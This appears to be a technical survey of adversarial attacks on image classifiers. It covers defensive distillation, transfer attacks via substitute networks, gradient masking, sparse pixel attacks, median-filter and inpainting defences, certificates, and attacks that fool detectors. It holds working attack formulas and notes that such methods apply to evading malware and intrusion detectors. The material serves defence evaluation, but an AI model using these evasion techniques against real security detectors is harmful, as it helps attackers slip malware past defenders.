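In the third method, an attacker makes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and uses them against the distilled one, which doesn't require the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner argue that a robust defence has to stop such examples from transferring, because otherwise an attacker can make them on a model that is easier to attack.

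An example that only just crosses the boundary does not transfer reliably, because another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the confidence margin κ to require a larger lead for the target class. At κ = 20, the target is about 485 million times as probable as the next most probable class on the network used to make the example.

Carlini and Wagner first tested two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, adversarial examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

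In both cases κ refers to the logits of an ordinary network, so the two values are on roughly the same scale. The higher value suggests that the distilled network's boundaries are somewhat further away or in slightly different places, which fits the modest increases in distance on MNIST.

Increasing κ also makes the change to the image larger, and Carlini and Wagner do not report the distances at κ = 40. The transfer result therefore shows that the distilled network shares the ordinary network's mistakes, but only the direct attacks show how small a change is enough to exploit them.

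### Attacks through a substitute

An attacker can also succeed without the distilled network's weights or training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) train a substitute network using only the labels that the target network gives to images they choose. Four of the six researchers had helped design defensive distillation.

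The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as 100 MNIST digits, obtains the target's label for each and trains the substitute on them. The attacker then makes a new image from each existing one:

x + λ · sign(∂Fₗ/∂x).

Here l is the label the target assigned, Fₗ is the substitute's output for that label and λ is a step size, typically 0.1. Each new image is shifted in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, so labelling it helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. The attacker gets the target's labels for the new images, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. The training set doubles each time, so three rounds take it from 100 images to 800.

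The researchers tested this approach on MNIST classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms. Using substitutes trained with 800 labels and the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, they fooled the Amazon classifier on 96.19% of images and the Google classifier on 88.94%.

In "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning", Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation by training their own MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed its gradient on the distilled network. It succeeded at all three temperatures when they computed the gradient on an undefended substitute, a second network trained to imitate the distilled one.

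The same paper shows that larger changes transfer better. The average transfer rate rose from 14.70% to 55.53% when the share of altered pixels rose from 7.14% to 28.57%, using a version of JSMA that kept changing pixels after fooling the substitute. These targets were undefended, but the pattern is consistent with the effect of κ.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, is a simple example. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but it still has adversarial examples. In their account, distillation reduces the gradients around the training points, but an undistilled substitute model still has the gradients the attack needs.

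Comparing direct attacks with attacks transferred from a substitute network can reveal gradient masking. An attacker who knows a network's weights can always ignore them and use a substitute, so knowing the weights cannot make the best available attack weaker. If a transferred attack succeeds more often than a direct one, the direct attack has failed to make use of the weights.

Papernot and colleagues found the same pattern in a network adversarially trained with small changes (ε = 0.15). At an attack strength of 0.3, the direct fast gradient sign attack succeeded on 10.12% of images and the transferred attack on 38.54%. When they trained the network with changes of 0.3 instead, both rates were close to 1%. They concluded that protecting a network only against very small changes tends to mask its gradients, and that defending against larger ones is more promising.

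*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalises this. If a defence hinders the search for adversarial examples but does not correct the model's mistakes, an attacker can evade it with adversarial examples made on another model.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives further evidence with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients and needs only the network's final label. The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually closer to the original, keeping only steps that preserve the misclassification. It defeated distilled networks on which the fast gradient sign method failed, and the paper concludes that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

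That paper also says that the earlier attacks regain almost all their effectiveness when applied to the logits. This simplifies what Carlini and Wagner found, since they reported that JSMA-Z, which already used the logits, failed. JSMA worked again when they rescaled the logits before applying the softmax.

### The fast gradient sign results

One result did not fit Carlini and Wagner's explanation. In their July 2016 report, Papernot and McDaniel had shown that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This attack uses only the sign of each derivative, so it should work with tiny gradients as long as the computer does not round them to zero. Dividing the logits by T prevents the rounding, so it should restore the attack. But Carlini and Wagner write that distillation "still remains effective" after the division and they cannot explain why.

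They cite Papernot and McDaniel for this finding, but Papernot and McDaniel's report describes only the standard procedure and does not mention dividing the logits, so it is unclear who ran the test with rescaled logits, or at what value of ε.

Whatever the explanation, the result is not good evidence of robustness. Papernot and McDaniel's experiment allowed every pixel to change by 0.3. On the distilled MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.14 for the easiest target. So for a typical image, adversarial examples existed well within the 0.3 limit, and the single-step attack missed them.

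In the substitute experiment, a single fast gradient sign step fooled distilled networks when its direction came from another network. The distilled networks were therefore vulnerable to such steps, but their own gradients at the original image pointed in a less useful direction. This could happen if the gradient changes quickly between the image and the decision boundary, making the gradient at the image a poor guide for one large step. If so, rescaling alone would not have fixed the single-step attack.

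### The extended version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel accept that attackers can evade the original defence using substitute models or optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They propose a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the reason for the logits to grow.

The new version still trains two networks, but the first one now supplies a measure of its uncertainty instead of soft labels. The researchers run each training image through it several times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of the neurons. They calculate how much the logits vary between runs:

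σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²,

where zⱼᵐ is the logit of class j in run m, z̄ⱼ is its average over the runs and N is the number of runs. They used 20 runs, because more made little difference.

The second network has an extra class for outliers. Each training image's label assigns the outlier class a probability of 0.9 · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ, where σ(x) is the image's variation and σₘₐₓ is the largest variation found for any image. The remaining probability goes to the correct class. For example, an image with half the maximum variation is labeled 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for the correct class. This training is meant to make the network classify unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial examples, as outliers.

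The researchers also add a term to the training loss to deal with smaller changes:

−γ · max(maxⱼ zⱼ(x) − zₗ(x), κ),

where l is the correct class, j runs over the other classes except the outlier class, γ = 0.0005 and κ = 40. The printed formula is probably wrong. Unless a wrong class leads by more than 40, the outer maximum is simply 40, so the term is constant and has no effect on training.

The defence was tested on MNIST against the fast gradient method, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. It counted as successful if the network gave the original label or put the image in the outlier class. The three attacks fooled the undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images, respectively. The defended network handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples correctly when their L2 distance from the original image was below 4. Above a distance of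 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself.

The optimisation attack could still succeed when its confidence margin was between 2 and 2.5, a range Papernot and McDaniel call an "evasion window". This is a serious gap in a defence meant to answer Carlini and Wagner, because an attacker chooses the margin and can pick a value inside the window.

The new version of defensive distillation did better on gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on substitute networks, whether defended or not, fooled the defended network about as often as examples made on it directly. With the original defence, transferred attacks had worked where direct ones failed. This difference suggests that the new version relies less on hiding gradients, although it does not show that the attacks found the closest adversarial examples.

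The defence also reduced accuracy. After ten rounds of training, the defended network classified 97.28% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, so it made about 70% more errors. Papernot and McDaniel describe their evaluation as preliminary and suggest combining the method with adversarial training.

### Later accounts of the defence

Surveys continued to present defensive distillation as an option after these attacks. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (2021) calls it "still potent" and reports its proponents' view that it works better against white-box attacks than black-box ones. That pattern indicates gradient masking rather than strength. The survey discusses gradient masking as a separate defence and explains how substitute models defeat it, although Papernot and colleagues had already classified distillation as gradient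 masking.

*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) is more cautious. It reports that the original defence fails against a black-box attack because of gradient masking, and describes the 2017 version as an attempt to avoid that problem. It also repeats Papernot and McDaniel's view that the method is attractive mainly because the defender does not have to generate adversarial examples. Not having to generate them makes the defence more convenient but does not make it more robust.

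*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness* reported in 2025 that training at high temperatures made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. But larger logits could produce this resistance without moving adversarial examples any further from the original inputs. Ruling this out would require rescaling the logits before computing gradients, measuring the smallest successful change to the input at each temperature, and trying adversarial examples made on a network trained at T = 1.

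## Later sparse attacks and defences against them

JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed, and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack never unfreezes a pixel it has frozen. The first improved versions of JSMA fixed its scoring rule but kept this weakness. The strongest sparse attacks of 2026 instead swap chosen pixels for others throughout the search. When allowed to change up to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, they reduce the accuracy of networks trained to resist L2 or L∞ attacks to below 12%.

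### JSMA without a fixed target or direction

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* presents an attack that does not require choosing in advance a target class or whether to brighten or darken pixels. In each iteration, the attack computes α and β for every pair of pixels and every class, including the true one, and picks the pair and class with the largest −α · β. It then moves both pixels in the direction that raises the class's output if the class is wrong, or lowers it if the class is the true one. The attack keeps a record of past moves to prevent pixels from oscillating, and it stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

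The same score works for both directions because −α · β is positive whenever α and β have opposite signs. With softmax outputs, β equals −α, so the rule picks the pair that most changes the probability of any one class.

The table gives the average number of changed values for attacks that use softmax outputs. The networks had gone through distillation at T = 1, which made little difference to the attacks. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

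| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, raising pixels | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| JSMA, lowering pixels | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Maximal JSMA's wider choice helped on MNIST, but on the other two datasets it changed more values than ordinary JSMA did when it raised pixels. A greedy attack with more options can make more progress in its first step and still need more steps in total. The ordinary JSMA figures count only the easiest target class for each image, and an attacker must try all nine to find it. Maximal JSMA needs only one run, although each iteration compares all ten classes.

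The same experiments are relevant to Carlini and Wagner's report that JSMA-Z fails on distilled networks, a failure that larger logits alone cannot explain. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* reports that, on networks distilled at T = 100, softmax attacks succeeded on at most 5% of images, while every attack that used logits succeeded on at least 95.6%. On MNIST, the ordinary targeted attack that used logits and increased pixel values needed fewer changes at T = 100 than at T = 1 (37.1 compared with 52.0). These tests were easier than the original ones because they set no limit on the number of changes and counted only the easiest target, but they still show that distillation does not reliably stop JSMA-Z.

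### Weighting the saliency map

In Weighted JSMA, Combey and colleagues correct JSMA-Z's equal treatment of all rival classes by multiplying each rival's derivative by its probability:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t

The score is still αᵢ · |βᵢ| for pixels with α > 0 and β < 0, and the attack still works on pairs of pixels. The target's log-probability rises at a rate of (1 − Fₜ) · αᵢ − βᵢ, so a small enough change to any pixel that meets both conditions makes the target more likely. The new rule rejects the pixel from the earlier example, which JSMA-Z accepts although it makes the target less likely, because the pixel's weighted β is 1.8.

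Taylor JSMA also multiplies both αᵢ and βᵢ by 1 − xᵢ, the amount by which the pixel can still brighten, so the score scales with (1 − xᵢ)². A pixel already at 0.8 scores a twenty-fifth as much as a black pixel with the same derivatives.

Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. In both datasets, they limited each attack to changing about 112 values in the image.

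| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The averages cover only successful attempts. The better attacks succeed on harder cases, which raise their averages, so the table probably understates the improvement. JSMA's 87% success rate is lower than the 97% in the original paper because this MNIST network was more accurate. On a less accurate network, JSMA reached 96.7% and both new versions exceeded 99.5%.

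The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack still changed fewer values. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 99.89% of the time with an average of 24.97 changes, but producing nine examples one by one took about an hour and a half on a GPU. The weighted and Taylor attacks took 100 seconds, so they were at least 54 times faster. The averages come from different sets of images, so the gap between 25 and 37 changes is approximate.

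The speed ratio depends heavily on the software. Carlini and Wagner found their L0 attack only 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised JSMA, but ordinary users are more likely to see a larger ratio. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, also used a public version of JSMA and the original Carlini-Wagner code. On CIFAR-10, JSMA took 8.4 seconds per example and the L0 attack took 367, a ratio of 44.

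The difference in running time grows with an untargeted attack on many classes. Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 images of German traffic signs, which fall into 43 classes. An untargeted version of Taylor JSMA took 11 minutes, succeeded on 96.87% of the images and changed 15.86 values per image on average. The Carlini-Wagner attack took three days, succeeded on 97.81% and changed 13.56. Changing about two fewer values per image is rarely worth so much computation when testing a network on thousands of images, but it may be when estimating the smallest change that fools a network.

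### Malware and tabular data

Sparse attacks suit data in which each feature has a separate meaning. For example, a malware detector might represent a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for access to contacts or calls a certain function. Each feature either stays the same or flips, so every change has size 1. The L∞ distance is then 1 for any change, and the squared L2 distance equals the number of changed features. That number is therefore the natural measure of distance. JSMA's full steps also produce valid values without rounding.

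The attacker also has to leave some features alone. Removing the code that steals data would defeat the program's purpose, but adding an unused permission doesn't stop the program from working. JSMA can handle this restriction easily, because the attacker can limit the search to features that are safe to add and use the version that raises feature values. Grosse and colleagues applied JSMA to Android malware this way in 2016. According to Combey and colleagues, the attack's speed and simplicity have also made it popular for testing intrusion detection. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one harmful program that the detector accepts, so a low success rate can be enough in these settings.

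*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the further difficulty of tabular data with a loan application, which may contain an income, a marital status, a type of employment and some blank fields. Each field has its own scale and distribution, and the fields depend on one another. People reading the form can easily spot an altered entry, whereas they may overlook a slight change spread over a whole photograph. Sparsity is therefore one of the benchmark's four measures of how noticeable an attack is; another is closeness to the original record.

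However, a change with a low count can still be implausible. Changing an applicant's employment from "retired" to "student" alters one field but may contradict the applicant's stated age. The count can also be misleading if a model stores a category as several yes-or-no inputs. Switching categories then turns one input off and another on, so the L0 distance is 2 for what the applicant would regard as one change. LowProFool, an attack designed for tables, weights each numerical feature based on correlation so that it avoids the features people are most likely to check.

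### How current L0 attacks search

Most recent L0 attacks on images let the attacker change a fixed number of pixels, k, to any colour, and succeed if the network misclassifies the result. An attack therefore has to choose both the pixels and their colours.

Sparse-RS is a random search that needs only the network's outputs. It starts with k random pixels. In each step it swaps some of them for other randomly chosen pixels and sets each channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. At first it swaps 80% of the k pixels at a time, and it halves this share at fixed points until it swaps only one or two, so it can drop a useless pixel at any stage.

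Sparse projected gradient descent (sparse PGD) stores a mask of which pixels to change, with a continuous score for each pixel, separately from the colour values. Gradient steps adjust the mask and the colour values in turn, and the attack draws a new mask when it stops making progress. It has two versions, with and without gradient projection, and neither is stronger on every network.

*σ-zero*, by contrast, is a minimal-distortion attack. It replaces the pixel count with a smooth function that has a useful gradient:

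the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over all values i.

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09 and an unchanged value contributes nothing. Gradient descent can therefore push small changes towards zero, and the attack sets the smallest ones to exactly zero as it runs.

The usual test of a network's resistance to sparse changes is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs Sparse-RS and both versions of sparse PGD and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. The three attacks fail on different networks. Sparse PGD accepts every gradient step, so it does badly where the gradient is misleading. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, which makes it slow on networks where they would have pointed to the right pixels.

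### What a gradient reveals about one pixel

Many sparse attacks since JSMA have relied on derivatives to choose large changes, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well this works. It used the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which an attack has to push below zero to succeed.

The estimated effect on the margin of changing pixel i by v is the margin's gradient at that pixel times v, summed over the colour channels. The paper proves that the error of this estimate is at most λᵢC/2, where C is the number of channels, usually three, and λᵢ describes how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. For an attack that changes every pixel slightly, the corresponding error shrinks as the change gets smaller. A sparse attack moves each pixel it alters across much of its range, so the error can be larger than the estimated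 gain.

To see how often that happens, the researchers stopped a search partway through on each of 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks and tried every possible single-pixel addition and removal, computing the true margin each time. After about 1,000 steps, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the ImageNet networks, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On two of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the pixels predicted to help the attack most made it slightly worse on average.

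Other uses of the gradient were more reliable. For a pixel already in the set, the gradient predicted fairly well how much the attack would lose if that pixel were removed, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 on the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The sign of the gradient also helped to choose a colour. If every channel must be 0 or 1, a pixel has eight possible colours, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. Guessing from the signs found it 26% to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet.

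The paper turns these findings into an attack called gradient-guided random search. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw some pixels to add, slightly favouring those that the gradient ranks highly.
2. Draw the same number to remove, strongly favouring those that seem to contribute least.
3. Choose the new pixels' colours from the signs of the gradient.
4. Run the network on the new image and keep the exchange only if the margin falls.

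The attack draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations its score lies above the average. T is 4 when adding pixels to the set and 1 when removing them, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as likely as an average one to be added and 7.4 times as likely to be removed. The attack also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it accepts an exchange.

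The last step matters most. When the attack was made to accept every exchange, it failed on between 9 and 29 percentage points more images. A simplified calculation in the paper shows why. Suppose that 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and that the attack may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

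### Results on adversarially trained networks

The table shows the network's accuracy after each attack, counting images it had misclassified from the start as errors. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, and the sparse PGD column gives the better of its two versions.

| Network and pixel budget | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided search |
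|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ (WideResNet), 20 pixels | 8.7% | 5.8% | 18.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 (ResNet-18), 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ (ResNet-50), 50 pixels | 10.6% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ (XCiT), 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

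With 20 pixels, the new attack reduced accuracy to between 3.1% and 11.8% on all nine CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained for L2 or L∞. Adversarial training for one distance therefore gives only limited protection against attacks bounded by another. This is expected for L∞ because training typically covers changes of about 0.03 to each value, while a sparse attack can change a value by 1.

Gradient-guided search beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 main comparisons. The exception was the L2-trained ResNet-18 in the table. The search also needs less computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the search uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, and sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 70,000.

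It does not make the other attacks redundant. Across all the CIFAR-10 comparisons, it broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, while sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that it missed. On XCiT, combining the two lowered the remaining accuracy to 23.4%, so it is worth running both when compute allows.

σ-zero's weak results on CIFAR-10 partly reflect a different aim, since it looks for the fewest pixels instead of spending the whole budget. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 it did about as well as the new attack. No independent group's results support the new attack's figures yet, but the researchers chose its settings on images that they did not use for the comparison, which makes a lucky choice of settings less likely to explain them.

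### Filters that remove isolated pixels

Sparse attacks tend to leave isolated pixels with extreme colours. A median filter removes them by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. In a three-by-three window, for example, a single white pixel surrounded by eight dark ones becomes dark, because the median of the nine values is dark.

Xu and colleagues tested median filtering on 100 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected network misclassified every example from the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. With a two-by-two-pixel median filter, it correctly classified 85% to 88% of them, depending on the attack's target class, and 76% to 84% of the JSMA examples. Rounding colours to fewer levels, which works well against small changes, did little against sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 because it leaves pixel values of 0 and 1 unchanged. The median filter also blurs unaltered images,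 and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.84% to 89.29%.

To avoid this loss, Xu and colleagues use the filter to detect attacks instead. Their detector runs the network on the original and the filtered image and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The sum is close to 0 if the predictions agree and reaches 2 if the network assigns probability 1 to a different class for each image. The detector flags an image if the sum exceeds a threshold, which about 95% of ordinary images stay below. Combined with two other filters, the detector caught at least 98% of successful Carlini-Wagner L0 examples on CIFAR-10 and at least 83% of successful JSMA examples.

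An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the attack. Warren He and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding the difference in predictions to the penalty of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They reported a 100% success rate against one version of the detector. Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their final MNIST detector, which has a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when it had no target class and on 24% when it aimed for the least likely class.

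Xu and colleagues object that many of the resulting images look suspicious, and that the success rate falls to 1% or less if no pixel may change by more than 0.3. That limit makes sense for L∞ attacks but not for sparse ones. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on MNIST, both JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed some pixels by almost the full range.

A sparse attack adapted to the filter would test it more directly. Such an attack could place two white pixels in the same two-by-two window. The window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues take the larger, so the filter would output white. This weakness may be why the two-by-two filter corrected at most 39% of the Carlini-Wagner L0 examples on MNIST, while the three-by-three filter corrected up to 67%. An attacker can also run Sparse-RS on the filter and network together as one classifier, since random search does not need a gradient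 through the filter.

### Repairing suspicious pixels

*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes AEPecker, a program that changes only the pixels that look suspicious. It marks pixels with an extremely low or high value in at least one colour channel. It leaves out pixels that are bright in all three, which are often sky, and large connected areas, which are probably part of the scene. It then fills in the marked pixels from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting. A second neural network compares the input image with the repaired one to decide whether someone has altered the input.

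On CIFAR-10, the repair raised accuracy on successful Carlini-Wagner L0 examples from zero to 87.3%, compared with 79.8% for a median filter. On JSMA examples, accuracy was 96.1% with the repair and 85.3% with the filter. These are the best results from several settings, and the best setting differed between the two attacks, but a defender has to choose one without knowing which attack to expect. With the setting that worked best against Carlini-Wagner, accuracy on JSMA examples was 88.8%. The detector caught 98.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 99.5% of JSMA examples, with false alarms on 2% of ordinary images.

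Zuo and colleagues also tried an adapted attack that ran the L0 attack, repaired each intermediate image and checked whether the result still fooled the network. If it did not, the attack started again, up to ten times. Only seven of 100 attempts evaded the detector. They conclude that sparse attacks cannot easily avoid extreme pixel values, because about 90% of the changed pixels ended up with them.

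This is weak evidence, because the attack never used the detector's own gradient and was still designed to change as few pixels as possible. An attacker could make each change less extreme by changing a few more pixels. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* shows that this requires a moderate number of extra changes. When no value could change by more than 0.5, its attack still succeeded on about 98% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, while the average number of changes rose from 14.9 to 31.5 on MNIST and from 17.4 to 23.3 on CIFAR-10. A black MNIST pixel that rises to 0.5 is mid-grey, so AEPecker would not mark it. AEPecker also leaves large connected patches alone, so it would not repair changes that form one.

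Attackers can also give up strict sparsity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared attacks under ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2. They found the best balance between concentrated and smooth changes at p from 1.3 to 1.5. They did not test filters, but a smooth change gives a median filter fewer isolated values to remove.

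### Training on sparse examples

Adversarial training does not depend on what the altered pixels look like. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 sparse adversarial examples to the MNIST training set and trained new networks. When the examples came from Taylor JSMA, that attack's success rate fell from 98.68% to 87.36%, and the average number of changes it made rose from 35.5 to 54.5. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, to about 99.3%. The protection is modest, partly because the researchers had made the examples in advance on an older network, so the attack could still search for examples that the new network had not been trained on.

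Sparse adversarial training instead generates new adversarial examples throughout training by running sparse PGD on the current network. Sparse TRADES is a variant that also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and attacked images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with each method, where attacks during training could change up to 120 pixels. The table gives each network's accuracy under attacks that can change up to 20 pixels.

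| Attack | Sparse adversarial training | Sparse TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse PGD, better version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| Gradient-guided search | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| All of these together | 31.9% | 56.3% |

Both networks resist sparse attacks far better than networks trained against L2 or L∞ attacks, none of which kept more than 11.8% accuracy. But testing the first network only with the attack used in its training would have put its accuracy at 75%, more than twice its accuracy after all the attacks.

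Sparse-RS does better than sparse PGD here although it uses less information about the network, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Direct measurements are consistent with this. On both networks, ranking the pixels to add by gradient was worse than random, and the gradient's signs were no better than chance at choosing colours. However, gradient-guided search beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sparse TRADES network, and the paper gives no explanation for this.

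### Certificates from hidden pixels

A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can succeed. One way to obtain a certificate for L0 is to hide most of an image. The defender gives the network k randomly chosen pixels out of the image's d, marks the rest as missing and records the predicted class. The defender repeats this many times with different selections and takes the class predicted most often. The defender has to train the network on such incomplete images.

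An attacker who alters r pixels can influence only those votes in which at least one altered pixel is visible. The share of such votes is

Δ = 1 − (d − r choose k) / (d choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to select k items from n. If a class wins a share p of the votes on the original image, it keeps at least p − Δ after any change to r pixels, whatever their new colours. As long as p − Δ is above one half, the class still wins.

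For an MNIST image with 45 of its 784 pixels visible, eight altered pixels give Δ = 0.38, so the certificate requires the winning class to have more than 88% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 11 altered pixels. Showing only 20 pixels raises this limit to 26, but the network makes more mistakes because it sees less of the image. In practice the defender estimates p from a sample of selections, so the certificate holds only with high statistical confidence.

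Levine and Feizi introduced this method in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2020). They certified a median of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, meaning that for half of the images, the prediction is guaranteed to withstand changes to up to that many pixels. The MNIST figure is close to the average of 8.5 pixels that the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needed to change for the easiest target on an undefended network. The ImageNet figure is below the budgets of 20 to 100 pixels in the 2026 attack comparison.

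A stronger attack can overturn a robustness result from adversarial training, but it cannot overturn a certificate. An attacker can still evade a certificate by altering more pixels than it covers, even if each change is slight. For example, a guarantee for changes to 8 pixels does not cover a faint change to all 784.

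## Using Carlini-Wagner attacks to test defences

After defensive distillation failed, researchers began using the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack as a standard test of new defences. The tester runs the attack on the defended network and measures how often it succeeds and how much it has to change the image. If it finds adversarial examples close to the originals, the defence is weak. If it finds none, the defence may work, or the attack may be badly set up or unsuited to that defence.

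### Ten detectors

By 2017, several research groups had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the ordinary network, unaware that there is a detector.
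- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a similar system on other data and relies on transfer.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool it and the classifier together.

Some detectors failed even against the zero-knowledge attacker. One detector, which reads the classifier's hidden layers, had caught 99% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. Against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the attack slightly brightened pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always black in real MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

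For the perfect-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner extended the attack's loss to cover the detector. Suppose that a separate network gives a score D(x), which is positive when it flags an image. They treated "flagged" as an extra class with the logit

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

If the highest ordinary logit is 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra "flagged" class a logit of 15, so the prediction is "flagged". A score of −0.2 gives that class a logit of 8, so the prediction is the ordinary class with the highest logit. The L2 attack can run unchanged on the enlarged set of classes, and any input that reaches the target class also evades the detector.

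This approach failed against a detector that runs the network 30 times with different neurons switched off and flags images whose predictions vary. The detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It measures variation in softmax probabilities, so no single value of c suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner instead sampled several networks, each with a fixed set of neurons switched off, and added up their logit-difference penalties. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so a tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the defence.

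The table gives the average L2 distances for perfect-knowledge attacks on six of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
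| Variation when neurons are switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring with a three-by-three average | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase |

The attacks nearly always succeeded, so the distances reveal differences between the six detectors that success rates alone would hide. Two detectors nearly doubled the distance on MNIST, enough for people to begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, switching off neurons raised the distance about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken.

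The limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well. When attacker and defender each trained on half of the MNIST data, transferred examples fooled the extra-class detector 98% of the time. Their average distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for transfer between two undefended networks.

### Defences that hide gradients

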